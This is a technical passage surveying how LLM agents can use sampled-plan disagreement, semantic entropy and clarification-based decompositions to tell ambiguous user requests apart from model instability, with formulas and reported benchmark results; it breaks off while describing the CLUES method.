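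The agreement share is also imprecise. Mehta applies Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average of independent draws can stray from its expected value. With $s^*$ for the true probability of the most likely outcome, the bound is

$$\Pr\left[\,|\hat{s}_k - s^*| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2k}}\,\right] \ge 1-\delta.$$

At 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the margin on either side is 0.78 for three samples, 0.43 for ten and 0.30 for twenty. By this standard, the agent learns almost nothing from three samples. With ten, an observed share of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.07 to 0.93. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take 185 samples.

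Hoeffding's bound is conservative because it doesn't use the shape of the distribution. For five matches in ten samples, an exact binomial interval is about 0.19 to 0.81, which is narrower but still wide. Both calculations assume that the outcome was chosen before sampling, but the agreement share uses whichever cluster turns out to be largest, which biases it upwards. If two interpretations are equally likely, the larger cluster will contain 6.2 of the ten plans on average, rather than five.

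These calculations also assume that the runs are independent, which is another reason to run each plan in its own copy of the environment.

### Entropy is too low in small samples

An entropy calculated from observed cluster shares is too low on average, because it gives no weight to clusters that the samples missed. A standard first correction, which *Complexity in animal communication* (2013) applies to animal calls, adds $(M-1)/2S$ nats for $M$ clusters and $S$ samples. For request A this is 0.1, which raises the entropy from 1.03 to 1.13. The correction tends to be too small, because $M$ should include the missed clusters but we can count only the observed ones.

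Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a small catch. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of all unseen clusters, is

$$\hat{M} = \frac{f_1}{n},$$

where $f_1$ is the number of clusters that contain exactly one sample. If ten plans split five, three, one and one, two of the ten are alone in their clusters, so the estimated chance that the next plan will do something new is 20%. For a split of five, three and two, the estimate is zero, which is too confident. It also breaks down when every sample is different.

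*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* combines Good-Turing with a count based on entailment scores to estimate the total number of clusters. Using this estimate to correct entropies from ten samples reduced their mean squared error, measured against entropies from a hundred samples, in all 20 combinations of model and question set. For a Mistral model on biomedical questions, the error fell from 2.04 to 0.73. In *SENECA*, McCabe and Huang (2026) propose another estimator, which looks for a value of the missing mass that matches the one predicted from it. In simulations with ten samples and more than ten clusters, it had the lowest average error for every type of distribution they tried. A variant came third among the methods they compared for detecting wrong answers, so a more accurate entropy doesn't necessarily make a better detector.

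The bias makes it hard to compare scores from different numbers of samples. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model write formal specifications for 161 programming tasks. These specifications state in logic what a program must do. The mean entropy was 1.44 bits with 5 samples, 2.84 with 30 and 3.17 with 50 (one bit is 0.69 nats). With 5 samples, the entropy can't exceed 2.32 bits even if they all differ. A threshold chosen for 5 samples would therefore be far too low for 30.

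### Choosing the temperature

The temperature affects the entropy and the chance of missing a minority interpretation. The table extends the earlier example, in which one token determines the plan, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% at a temperature of 1.

| Temperature | Probability of the rarest plan | Entropy in nats | Chance that ten samples miss the rarest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | 0.31 | 91% |
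| 0.5 | 11% | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 1.03 | 11% |
| 1.5 | 24% | 1.07 | 6% |

Most of the gain comes from raising the temperature to 1. Going higher adds little to the entropy of this one choice but makes all the other tokens in the plan more random, which will introduce some mistakes.

Farquhar and colleagues found that their method was not very sensitive to the details of sampling, but later experiments found larger effects. In *Inv-Entropy* (2025), the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.55 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.70 at 1.0 and 0.77 at 1.4. *HACK* (2025) found that more wrong answers looked certain at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026), models had to choose a function and fill in its arguments, which is closer to an agent's work. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduced AUROC by up to 0.09. Raising it to 1.5 increased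 AUROC by up to 0.04, but still higher temperatures undid the gain. For questions about images, *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) got its best results at temperatures between 0.8 and 1.0.

A temperature of about 1 is a reasonable default on this evidence, but it may not be the best setting for finding ambiguous goals, because these experiments mostly measured error detection. Models also differ in how sharp their token probabilities are at the same temperature. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) calibrated the temperature for each model, which made semantic entropy better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

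### Asking for several interpretations in one prompt

When a model doesn't let developers change the temperature, the main way to get more varied plans is to change the prompt. An agent can ask once for ten different plans instead of sending the same request ten times. In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin and Fokkens (2025) compared three methods: sampling responses independently, asking for a list of responses in one request, and generating responses one by one while showing the model the earlier ones. For the same budget, the list and one-by-one methods both gave more diverse responses than independent sampling, with similar quality.

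Asking the model to list several interpretations in one response is a good way to find a rare one, because the model conditions on what it has already written and can avoid repeating it. But the entries are not independent draws, so their counts don't measure how likely each interpretation is, and the formulas for missed interpretations, missing mass and agreement share don't apply. The model will also usually give five interpretations if the prompt asks for five, even when the original request is clear.

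Verbalized sampling tries to recover the lost probabilities by asking the model to state a probability for each response. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which asks for responses drawn at random from the full distribution. Stating probabilities doesn't seem to help the model find more answers. On simple questions with many valid answers, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that up to 20 answers from GPT-4o covered 67% of the possibilities when the prompt simply asked for all answers, and 62% with verbalized sampling. For Llama 8B, both figures were 67%.

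*Gacha Decoding* also describes a method that makes two calls for each response. The first samples a short statement of intent at a temperature of 1.2, and the second carries out that intent at the default temperature. This is useful for an ambiguous goal because it puts most of the randomness into choosing an interpretation, $P(d \mid q)$, and less into carrying it out, $P(a \mid d)$. The agent samples each intent independently, so it can still count how often each one appears, but the higher temperature makes the counts flatter than the model's own probabilities.

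### What the samples cost

Ten plans cost about ten times as much to generate as one. Mehta puts the price of three runs of a question-answering agent at $0.03 to $0.15 per task, depending on the model. Comparing the plans adds to this cost. Ten plans form 45 pairs, and kernel language entropy needs a similarity score for each pair. Clustering takes fewer comparisons, at most 24 for three clusters, because it checks each new plan against only one member of each cluster.

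Extra samples quickly become less useful when the aim is to detect errors. In the function-calling experiments, going from 10 samples to 30 improved AUROC by 0.01 to 0.03, and 40 were no better than 30. *Visual Semantic Entropy* found little improvement beyond about 15. Finding a rare interpretation can take more samples. If its probability is 0.1, you need 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

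Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, use fewer samples overall by drawing extra ones only for the questions that need them. Their method keeps a probability distribution over the possible values of the entropy, updates it after each sample, and stops when the estimate is precise enough. It needed 59% as many samples as the method of Farquhar and colleagues to reach the same AUROC. With two samples per question, its AUROC for a Llama 3.2 model on trivia was 0.77, compared with 0.70 for counting clusters.

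The probability a model assigns to its answer can give a useful estimate of the entropy from one sample. If an answer has a probability of 0.97, all other meanings share at most 3%, so the entropy must be low. This works for short answers but much less well for plans. A program of 300 tokens, each with a probability of 0.98, has a total probability of about 0.2%, even if every other program the model might write does the same thing.

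Another option that takes little compute is to score the model's single most likely output by its probability. In the function-calling experiments, semantic entropy with ten samples needed a tuned temperature or additional samples to match this method, and it never beat it by more than 0.02. Semantic entropy still did worse on the two test sets that included requests none of the available functions could serve. For predicting errors, the extra samples hardly justified the added compute. But a single output doesn't show what else the user might have meant, so it gives the agent no alternatives to ask about.

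An agent that only needs to know whether its plans differ can stop sampling at the first disagreement. With probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, as in request A, this takes 2.7 plans on average. The agent then draws the full ten or thirty samples only when the plans keep agreeing.

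## Why the spread alone cannot separate an unclear goal from a weak model

Sampling more plans gives an agent a better estimate of the cluster shares, but no information about the cause of the split. With ten thousand plans for each of requests A and B, it would know both sets of shares almost exactly, but the two sets would still be the same. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) proved a closely related result, that if a question may have several correct answers, no calculation on the model's output distribution can show how far the model is from the truth.

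### When one answer is correct

Tomov and colleagues compare two distributions over clusters of answers with the same meaning. The model's own distribution, $p$, is the one that sampling estimates. The true distribution, $p^*$, gives each correct answer its proper share of the probability. Their cross-entropy measures the total uncertainty, and it splits into two parts:

$$CE(p^*, p) = H(p^*) + KL(p^* \parallel p), \qquad KL(p^* \parallel p) = \sum_c p^*(c)\,\ln\frac{p^*(c)}{p(c)}.$$

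The entropy $H(p^*)$ is the aleatoric part, which is zero if the question has a single correct answer. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $KL$ is the epistemic part, which is zero only if the model's distribution matches the true one. This divergence measures the model's actual error, unlike the disagreement term in the formula from Lin and colleagues, so computing it requires knowing $p^*$.

If only the answer $y^*$ is correct, the divergence reduces to $-\ln p(y^*)$. In request B, where half of the plans are correct, it is $-\ln 0.5$, or 0.69 nats. High entropy implies a large error because it rules out a dominant cluster. With three clusters and an entropy of 1.03 nats, as in request B, no cluster can have a probability above about 51%. This limit also applies to the correct answer, so the error is at least 0.67 nats.

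A low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, because a model can be confident and wrong. Suppose that the entropy is low enough to put at least 99% of the probability on one cluster. If that cluster is correct, the error is at most 0.01 nats, but if it is wrong, the error is at least 4.6 nats. A model with a low average error can't make many mistakes that large. With $\gamma$ for the minimum probability of the leading cluster (here 99%), $\bar{L}$ for the average error over all questions, and $r$ for the share of questions on which the entropy is low, the share of confident answers that are wrong is at most

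$$\frac{\bar{L}}{-r\,\ln(1-\gamma)}.$$

If the average error is 0.3 nats and the entropy is low on 80% of the questions, at most 8% of the confident answers are wrong. This gives a sound basis for using semantic entropy to detect errors on trivia questions with one right answer.

### When several answers are correct

Neither guarantee holds if several answers are correct. Tomov and colleagues give the example of a patient who asks which medication to take for type 2 diabetes. Metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors are all plausible answers, though not equally likely ones. A model that outputs them in the right proportions has high entropy and no error, while a model that always outputs the same drug has zero entropy but a distribution far from the true one.

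Their proposition makes this general. For any distribution $p$ over $K$ clusters, there are two possible true distributions, $p^*_1$ and $p^*_2$, such that

$$KL(p^*_1 \parallel p) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad KL(p^*_2 \parallel p) \ge \ln K.$$

To prove this, let $p^*_1 = p$, and let $p^*_2$ put all its probability on the least likely cluster under $p$. That cluster has probability at most $1/K$ under $p$, so the error for $p^*_2$ is at least $\ln K$. For a split of five, three and two, the error could be zero or $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.61$ nats. Any score that depends only on $p$ has the same value in both cases.

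### The same argument for an ambiguous goal

Tomov and colleagues deliberately exclude ambiguity that a clarifying question could resolve, so applying their argument to missing information is an inference. The only change needed is to let $p^*$ stand for what the people who send a particular request actually want.

Suppose that half of the people who send request A want to delete files over 30 days old, 30% want a limit of 90 days, and 20% want to keep only the newest file. Then $H(p^*)$ is 1.03 nats and the model's error is zero, so the whole spread comes from the request. Everyone who sends request B wants the same correct program, so $H(p^*)$ is zero. The model's error is 0.69 nats, and the whole spread comes from the model. In both cases, the agent sees its candidate plans split into shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. No formula based on these three numbers alone can recover $H(p^*)$, which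 the agent needs to know before it decides whether to ask.

The argument also applies when the plans agree. If $p$ puts all its probability on one plan, the users may all want that plan, or they may want several different ones.

However, the argument applies only to functions of $p$. An agent also has the wording of the request and the contents of the plans, and it can fix one interpretation and sample again. The argument also doesn't establish how often each situation occurs, which only experiments can show. If most requests that produced a split of five, three and two were ambiguous, the split would still be useful evidence of ambiguity.

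### Tests on questions with several answers

Tomov and colleagues needed an estimate of $p^*$ to measure a model's error on questions with several answers. They estimated it for two existing question sets, MAQA and AmbigQA, by counting how often Wikipedia mentions the fact behind each answer. For the name of a princess in *Frozen*, they counted 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, which gives probabilities of 67% and 33%. The resulting datasets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, contain 468 and 2,553 questions. Counts from two other large text collections produced similar distributions.

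They then drew 30 answers to each question from six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and measured whether higher entropy went with larger error, on the same scale as AUROC. Semantic entropy scored between 0.73 and 0.91 on TriviaQA, whose questions have one correct answer, but only 0.57 to 0.67 on AmbigQA\* and 0.52 to 0.59 on MAQA\*. On the questions with the highest $H(p^*)$, many methods did worse than chance. This makes sense, since a model can match a widely spread $p^*$ only if its own answers are widely spread.

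Part of this drop comes from how Tomov and colleagues define error. Their measure penalizes a lack of variety, which a user might not mind. For example, a model that names Elsa 99% of the time and Anna 1% of the time never gives a wrong answer, but its error is about 0.89 nats. That is more than the 0.69 nats for request B, where half of the programs have bugs.

Agreement among samples better predicted whether an answer was correct when Cole and colleagues used a more lenient standard. On AmbigQA, its AUROC was 0.82 when they accepted any interpretation of the question, and fell only to 0.81 when the answer had to fit the interpretation the model had written down before answering. With a version of PaLM trained to follow instructions, agreement let the system answer 53% of the questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 27% when it used the model's own answer probabilities. Agreement can thus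 help an agent decide whether to trust an answer to an ambiguous question, but that doesn't mean it can detect the ambiguity.

### Detecting ambiguous questions

In 2023, Cole and colleagues tried to detect ambiguous questions by counting the samples that differed from the model's answer at temperature 0, by counting the distinct answers, and by using several prompts that asked the model to judge the question. None of these methods was more precise than flagging every question as ambiguous, which gives a precision of 53%.

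Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*. They drew ten samples at a temperature of 1 for each of about 2,000 AmbigQA questions, which people had labelled as ambiguous or clear. With Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy and the number of clusters each detected the ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.54.

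The model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes internally as it processes text, gave much better results. A simple classifier that used the hidden states at the end of the model's answer had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73, depending on the layer. In four other models, the entropy of the cluster shares scored between 0.49 and 0.54, while a classifier using the final layer scored between 0.71 and 0.73. The 0.49 came from a model trained specifically to recognize ambiguity.

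The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the classifier learned from labelled questions and the entropy score involved no training. The classifier may also have learned which topics and wordings people tend to label as ambiguous, rather than anything about the model's interpretations. Its advantage disappeared on TriviaQA, where a language model had supplied the labels. There, the hidden-state classifier scored 0.54 to 0.56 and semantic entropy scored 0.56. Still, the AmbigQA result fits the mathematical argument, since hidden states contain information about the question that the cluster shares don't. An agent that uses a model through a commercial interface usually can't read hidden states.

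Staliūnaitė and colleagues also give an example of the problem with treating all spread as error. "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has two valid answers, 256 for the total and 21 for the levels before the difficulty stops rising. An error predictor trained on semantic entropy put the probability of a wrong answer at 73.8%. When they added an estimate of ambiguity, the predicted probability fell to almost zero. But the ambiguity estimate was only slightly higher for the Pac-Man question (0.53) than for a question about the number of lines in a sonnet (0.44), which has only one answer.

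### Different answers that are all compatible

Spread can also come from answers that are all true under one interpretation. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares "What is the capital of Georgia?" with "Where is the Colosseum?" Georgia can mean the country or the US state, so the answers Tbilisi and Atlanta conflict. Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct answers to the second question. Lee, Park and colleagues call a question ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true under a single interpretation.

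By this definition, about a third of the factual questions in their test set were ambiguous. They scored detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 0 to 100. With Qwen2.5-14B, answer entropy scored 50 for finding ambiguous questions and 2 for finding clear ones, because it flagged nearly every question as ambiguous. Flagging every question would score about 50 and 0. A better threshold might have improved the result, so this is weaker evidence against entropy than an AUROC near 0.5.

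Their own detector, ARCHIVE, scored 61 and 86. It prompts a model for several possible answers, applies an entailment classifier to every pair, and gives the pattern of contradictions and an embedding of the question to a trained classifier. Much of the performance came from the wording of the question. On the full test set, which also includes malformed and open-ended questions, the average F1 over four types of question was 85.6 with the comparison of answers and 80.7 without it.

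Looking for contradictions would spare the user some unnecessary questions, but it wouldn't distinguish request A from request B. A buggy program contradicts a correct one just as much as a 30-day limit contradicts a 90-day limit. Lee and colleagues trained ARCHIVE to ignore a single false answer that conflicts with all the others. But in request B, three plans share one bug and two share another, so the contradictions look much like those between competing interpretations.

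### Clear and ambiguous versions of the same question

Differences in topic or difficulty can confuse comparisons between clear and ambiguous questions. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by using 539 groups of three related questions. In each group, one question has a single answer, one accepts any of several answers, and one is ambiguous because it lacks a key detail. In an example from the paper's instructions, a question about the first club to win three named football tournaments becomes ambiguous when the names are replaced with "all three of those tournaments". These ambiguous questions are closer to an agent's problem than those of Tomov and colleagues, because the user could supply the missing detail.

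The three models tested had 8 to 14 billion parameters and almost never asked for that detail. Llama asked in 19 of the 539 cases, Qwen in 4 and Gemma in none. But the prompt told them to provide only an answer, which probably discouraged questions.

Goloburda and colleagues measured how much accuracy improves when a system withholds its most uncertain answers. Their score, the prediction rejection ratio, is 0 for withholding answers at random and 1 for withholding the wrong ones first. On single-answer questions, semantic entropy scored 0.61 for both Llama and Gemma and 0.53 for Qwen. When they added ambiguous questions and counted every direct answer to them as wrong, the scores fell to 0.53 for Llama, 0.43 for Gemma and 0.39 for Qwen. They explain that some models stick to one interpretation and give the same answer every time, while others alternate between interpretations.

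The lower scores are still well above zero, so the spread contains some information. But the test counts mistakes on clear questions and answers to ambiguous questions as the same kind of failure. A measure can therefore score well by ranking requests like A and B above easy ones, even if it can't distinguish A from B. An agent using it could detect a problem but couldn't determine whether to ask the user or check its own work.

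### Disagreement from a more capable model

Most of the models in these experiments were small, and the questions were all short, most of them factual. A supporter of the method can reply that disagreement is better evidence of an ambiguous goal when it comes from a more capable model. If a model seldom makes mistakes on clear requests, an ambiguous goal is the most likely explanation for the disagreement that remains.

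Bayes' rule shows how much this could help. Suppose that 20% of requests are ambiguous, and that the plans disagree on 70% of the ambiguous requests and 40% of the clear ones. If the agent treats every disagreement as an alarm, the probability that an alarm is right is

$$P(\text{ambiguous} \mid \text{disagree}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.4} \approx 0.30.$$

If a stronger model disagrees on only 5% of clear requests, the same calculation gives 78%. The stronger model removes most of the false alarms, but the measure of spread is unchanged.

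This gain depends on the stronger model's candidate plans still disagreeing on ambiguous requests. Suppose the model has also learned which interpretation is most common, and its plans disagree on only 20% of those requests. The table shows the results for 1,000 requests, 200 of them ambiguous.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model, still disagrees on ambiguous requests | Stronger model, disagrees less on both |
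|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement on ambiguous requests | 70% | 70% | 20% |
| Disagreement on clear requests | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Total alarms | 460 | 180 | 80 |
| Correct alarms | 140 | 140 | 40 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 30% | 78% | 50% |
| Ambiguous requests missed | 60 | 60 | 160 |

With the lower rate for ambiguous requests, half of the alarms are correct, but the agent misses 160 of the 200 ambiguous requests. Agreement among the plans is also almost no evidence that a request is clear, since 17% of the 920 requests on which the plans agree are ambiguous, compared with 20% of all requests. If both rates fell by the same factor, the share of correct alarms would stay at 30%, because it depends on the ratio of the two rates.

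Even the weaker model in this example separates ambiguous requests from clear ones better than semantic entropy did on AmbigQA. A yes-or-no alarm that flags 70% of ambiguous requests and 40% of clear ones has an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.54 for semantic entropy. An AUROC of 0.54 would mean a gap of only 8 percentage points, for example 48% and 40%. Then 23% of the flagged requests would be ambiguous, barely more than if the agent had picked requests at random.

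### Do stronger models still disagree on ambiguous requests?

There is some evidence that stronger models vary their answers more when the input is ambiguous. According to *What Is a Clarification?* (2026), larger and more capable models tend to produce more of the valid answers to an ambiguous question. A model that knows only the 2016 version of a film, for example, can't give an answer that fits another version. In the classification tasks of *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), the most accurate model, which had 14 billion parameters, also spread its probability more evenly on ambiguous items. A model with 3 billion parameters made confident mistakes, such as misclassifying the word "bug" in a software context.

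By contrast, Tomov and colleagues compared four sizes of Gemma 3 and found that average entropy on questions with several answers fell substantially as the models grew. Larger models also matched the true distribution better, so some of the smaller models' extra spread was probably error. The table shows how well semantic entropy predicts a model's error.

| Model | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
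|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

As the models grew, entropy predicted error better on questions with one answer but worse on MAQA\*. Small models often gave arbitrary answers when they had learned none of the correct ones, so their entropy reflected missing knowledge. Instruction tuning weakened entropy as a guide to error even more, and agents normally use instruction-tuned models. On most questions, these models had zero entropy even when several answers were correct.

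Recent commercial models don't clearly avoid this problem. In *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (2026), response entropy predicted failures with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.66, depending on the model and the set of questions. The AUROC was near chance for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These figures are for predicting failures rather than ambiguity, and the questions were again factual.

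In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, ambiguous wording multiplied the conflict rate on HumanEval+ coding problems by 1.6 for CodeLlama, 3.9 for Qwen-2.5-Coder and 1.3 for Claude 3.5. These multipliers, which are the ratios that matter in Bayes' rule, did not rise consistently with the model's ability.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on Python tasks altered to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. On the original MBPP tasks, a model's programs all shared the same wrong behaviour about 10% of the time. This rose to over 50% on some of the altered versions, so the programs disagreed on fewer than half of those tasks. An alarm rate of 70% for ambiguous requests would then be too optimistic. If it were 45%, with the rate for clear requests still at 5%, 69% of the alarms would be right, but the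 agent would miss 110 of the 200 ambiguous requests instead of 60.

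## Separating ambiguity from instability by fixing the interpretation first

Requests A and B look alike only because the agent samples all its plans from the original wording. The agent can instead fix the interpretation first by listing what the user might have meant, rewriting the request once for each possibility, and sampling several plans from each version. If the plans agree within each interpretation but differ between interpretations, the request is ambiguous. If they differ within a single interpretation, the model is unstable.

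With $C$ for the interpretation and $Y$ for the cluster a plan falls into, the total spread splits into two parts:

$$H(Y) = I(Y;C) + H(Y \mid C).$$

$H(Y)$ is the entropy of all the plans pooled, and $H(Y \mid C)$ is the entropy of the plans within each interpretation, averaged across interpretations. The difference is the mutual information $I(Y;C)$, which measures how much the plans depend on the interpretation.

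For request A, suppose the agent lists three interpretations: a 30-day limit (50% probability), a 90-day limit (30%) and keeping only the newest file (20%). Every plan does what its interpretation specifies, so $H(Y \mid C)$ is zero and all 1.03 nats count as ambiguity. Request B has one interpretation, so $I(Y;C)$ is zero and all 1.03 nats count as instability. The agent can tell the two cases apart because it now knows which interpretation each plan came from.

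Many requests will involve both ambiguity and instability. Suppose "old" means 30 or 90 days with equal probability, and one plan in five has a bug that empties the folder, whichever limit it was given. The pooled plans then split 40%, 40% and 20%, with an entropy of 1.05 nats. Within each interpretation the split is 80% to 20%, or 0.50 nats, so the ambiguity accounts for the remaining 0.55 nats. The agent should ask about the limit and check its plans.

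Small samples inflate the estimate of $I(Y;C)$. Suppose the agent mistakes three paraphrases of request B for three interpretations and draws three plans for each. The true value is zero, but by chance the three groups will contain different mixtures of bugs, and the estimate will average 0.29 nats. Drawing ten plans per paraphrase lowers the average to about 0.07, but the agent then has to generate 30 plans.

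Instability can also have more than one cause. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes three sources of uncertainty: ambiguous input, knowledge gaps and decoding randomness. The last two both contribute to $H(Y \mid C)$, so the agent can't tell from a high value whether to lower the temperature or look for missing facts.

### Input clarification ensembling

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied this formula to language models in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*. The formula has the same form as the one for a committee of models, but the interpretation replaces the model's parameters. This reverses the meaning of the terms, so disagreement now shows ambiguity rather than a lack of knowledge.

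In Hou and colleagues' system, one model writes clarifications, such as "This country refers to the US" for a question about the president of "this country". The system adds each clarification to the question, has a second model answer the clarified question several times, and clusters the answers by meaning. They tested the method with GPT-3.5 on 200 AmbigQA questions and on AmbigInst, a set of instructions deliberately made ambiguous with ChatGPT. The table gives the AUROC for detecting ambiguous inputs.

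| Score | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Asking the model whether the input is ambiguous | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| $I(Y;C)$ with a model's clarifications | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| $I(Y;C)$ with the dataset's clarifications | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The third row is the realistic test, although GPT-4 wrote the AmbigQA clarifications with the 16 most similar labelled questions as examples. The last row is closer to an upper limit, because AmbigQA has clarifications only for questions that people had already labelled as ambiguous.

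Later tests gave lower scores. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) reports that the same method had an AUROC of 0.61 on AmbigQA with GPT-4 and between 0.62 and 0.65 with three newer models. On AmbiEnt, a set of ambiguous sentence pairs, it scored 0.51 to 0.55. The AmbigQA results conflict with the earlier 0.72 less than they seem to, because an AUROC measured on 200 questions has a standard error of about 0.04. Even so, 0.72 is probably too optimistic. An AUROC between 0.60 and 0.65 is better than semantic entropy usually achieves on these questions, but an agent relying on it would still ask many unnecessary questions.

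### Graded similarity and ambiguous phrases

Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, show that the formula works for any concave measure of uncertainty, not just the usual entropy. Concavity means that the uncertainty of an average distribution is at least the average of the separate uncertainties, so the part due to ambiguity can't be negative. Their method, spectral uncertainty, uses von Neumann entropy, the measure behind kernel language entropy, with similarities computed from embeddings. It can therefore count two close answers as less of a disagreement than two unrelated ones.

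One of their examples is the question of who has won the most World Series. If "who" means a team, every sample may name the New York Yankees, and if it means a player, every sample may name Yogi Berra. When the samples agree like this under each reading, all the uncertainty comes from the ambiguity.

Walha and colleagues had GPT-4o write up to ten clarifications per question and drew ten answers for each. On AmbigQA with Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, their method detected ambiguity with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.63 for clarification ensembling. With the larger Llama 4 Maverick, both methods scored 0.60. The gains were much bigger on AmbigInst, from 0.72 to 0.86 for Phi-4 and from 0.70 to 0.86 for Llama 4. The method's use of embeddings is a concern for an agent's plans, because embeddings can miss a single changed fact, such as a 90-day limit in place of a 30-day one.

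A single score for the whole request doesn't show what to ask about. ShaQ, the method that Lee, Yoon and Lee propose, first finds the ambiguous phrases and then divides $I(Y;C)$ among them. For a request $x$ with $n$ such phrases, the share of phrase $k$ is its Shapley value,

$$\phi_k = \sum_{A \subseteq N \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|A|!\,(n-|A|-1)!}{n!}\; I(Y; C_k \mid x, C_A),$$

where $N$ is the set of all the phrases, $A$ is a set of phrases already clarified, and $C_A$ is their meaning. In words, it is the average drop in entropy from clarifying phrase $k$, taken over every order in which the phrases could be clarified. The shares add up to $I(Y;C)$.

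Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the old log files on "the server". This could be the live server or the test server, and "old" could mean over 30 or over 90 days, with all four combinations equally likely. Every file on the test server is over 90 days old, so the age limit matters only on the live server. The total ambiguity is 1.04 nats, of which "the server" accounts for 0.69 and "old" for 0.35. The agent should ask about the server first, and if the user means the test server, it doesn't need a second question.

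With GPT-5.4-mini, ShaQ reached an AUROC of 0.78 on AmbiEnt, compared with 0.55 for clarification ensembling. On AmbigQA, ShaQ scored 0.64 and clarification ensembling scored 0.65 with the same model, so finding the phrases made no clear difference there.

### Simulating the user's reply

*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) introduced INTENT-SIM, which measures the spread of what users might mean without sampling any plans. The model writes the single clarifying question it considers most likely, then answers it ten times as the user, at a temperature of 0.5. An entailment classifier clusters the replies, and the entropy across the clusters is the score. In the published example, the user asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, and the model asks whether the user means awards won or nominations. Of the simulated replies, 80% chose awards won and 20% chose nominations,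 which gives an entropy of 0.50 nats.

Generating ten short replies takes much less compute than generating ten plans. But the score estimates $H(C)$, which can be larger than $I(Y;C)$. In a folder with one file aged 5 days and one aged 200 days, the three interpretations of "old" have an entropy of 1.03 nats, so INTENT-SIM would recommend asking a question even though every plan deletes the same file regardless of the answer.

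The method's success also depends entirely on its one clarifying question. For request A, if the model asks which folder to search, the simulated replies will be about folders, and the meaning of "old" will never come up.

Zhang and Choi tested whether a score could pick out the cases in which clarification would improve the model's output, which is harder than detecting ambiguity. They used GPT-3 and two Llama 2 models on question answering, translation and sentence entailment. INTENT-SIM had the best AUROC in four of six settings, but its scores ranged only from 0.50 to 0.63. On questions answered by GPT-3, it scored 0.628, compared with 0.625 for the entropy of ordinary sampled answers. When the system could request clarification on 30% of the questions, both methods achieved 49% of the improvement available from clarifying all of them. Newer models may simulate users better, but the experiment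 gives little reason to prefer INTENT-SIM's simulated replies over sampled answers.

### How CLUES separates the two causes

CLUES, the method in *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models*, scores ambiguity and instability separately. Its main application is clinical text-to-SQL, in which a model turns a researcher's question about patient records into a database query. For example, "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?" could refer to age at diagnosis or current age. For each interpretation, CLUES samples three queries, runs them, and has a model put the results into words.

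It then builds a graph with a node for every interpretation and every answer. A language model rates the similarity of each pair of interpretations and each pair of answers, and a link connects each answer to the interpretation it came from. As a matrix, the graph is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} W_{II} & W_{IR} \\ W_{RI} & W_{RR} \end{pmatrix},$$

where $W_{II}$ holds the similarities between interpretations, $W_{RR}$ those between answers, and the other two blocks the links. The ambiguity score, $H_I$, is the kernel language entropy of $W_{II}$, which is high if the interpretations really differ. The same calculation on $W_{RR}$ gives $H_R$, the usual pooled score, which serves as the baseline.

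With ordinary entropy, subtracting $H_I$ from the entropy of the whole graph would give the instability. But CLUES smooths each matrix before computing its entropy, so the subtraction rule no longer holds. In the experiments, it gave impossible negative values in 37% to 60% of cases. CLUES instead uses the Schur complement,

$$S = W_{RR} - W_{RI}\,W_{II}^{-1}\,W_{IR},$$

after adding a small constant to the diagonal of $W_{II}$ so that the inverse exists. The second term is the similarity between answers that their interpretations explain, much as a regression line explains part of the variation in a set of measurements. $S$ is the remainder.

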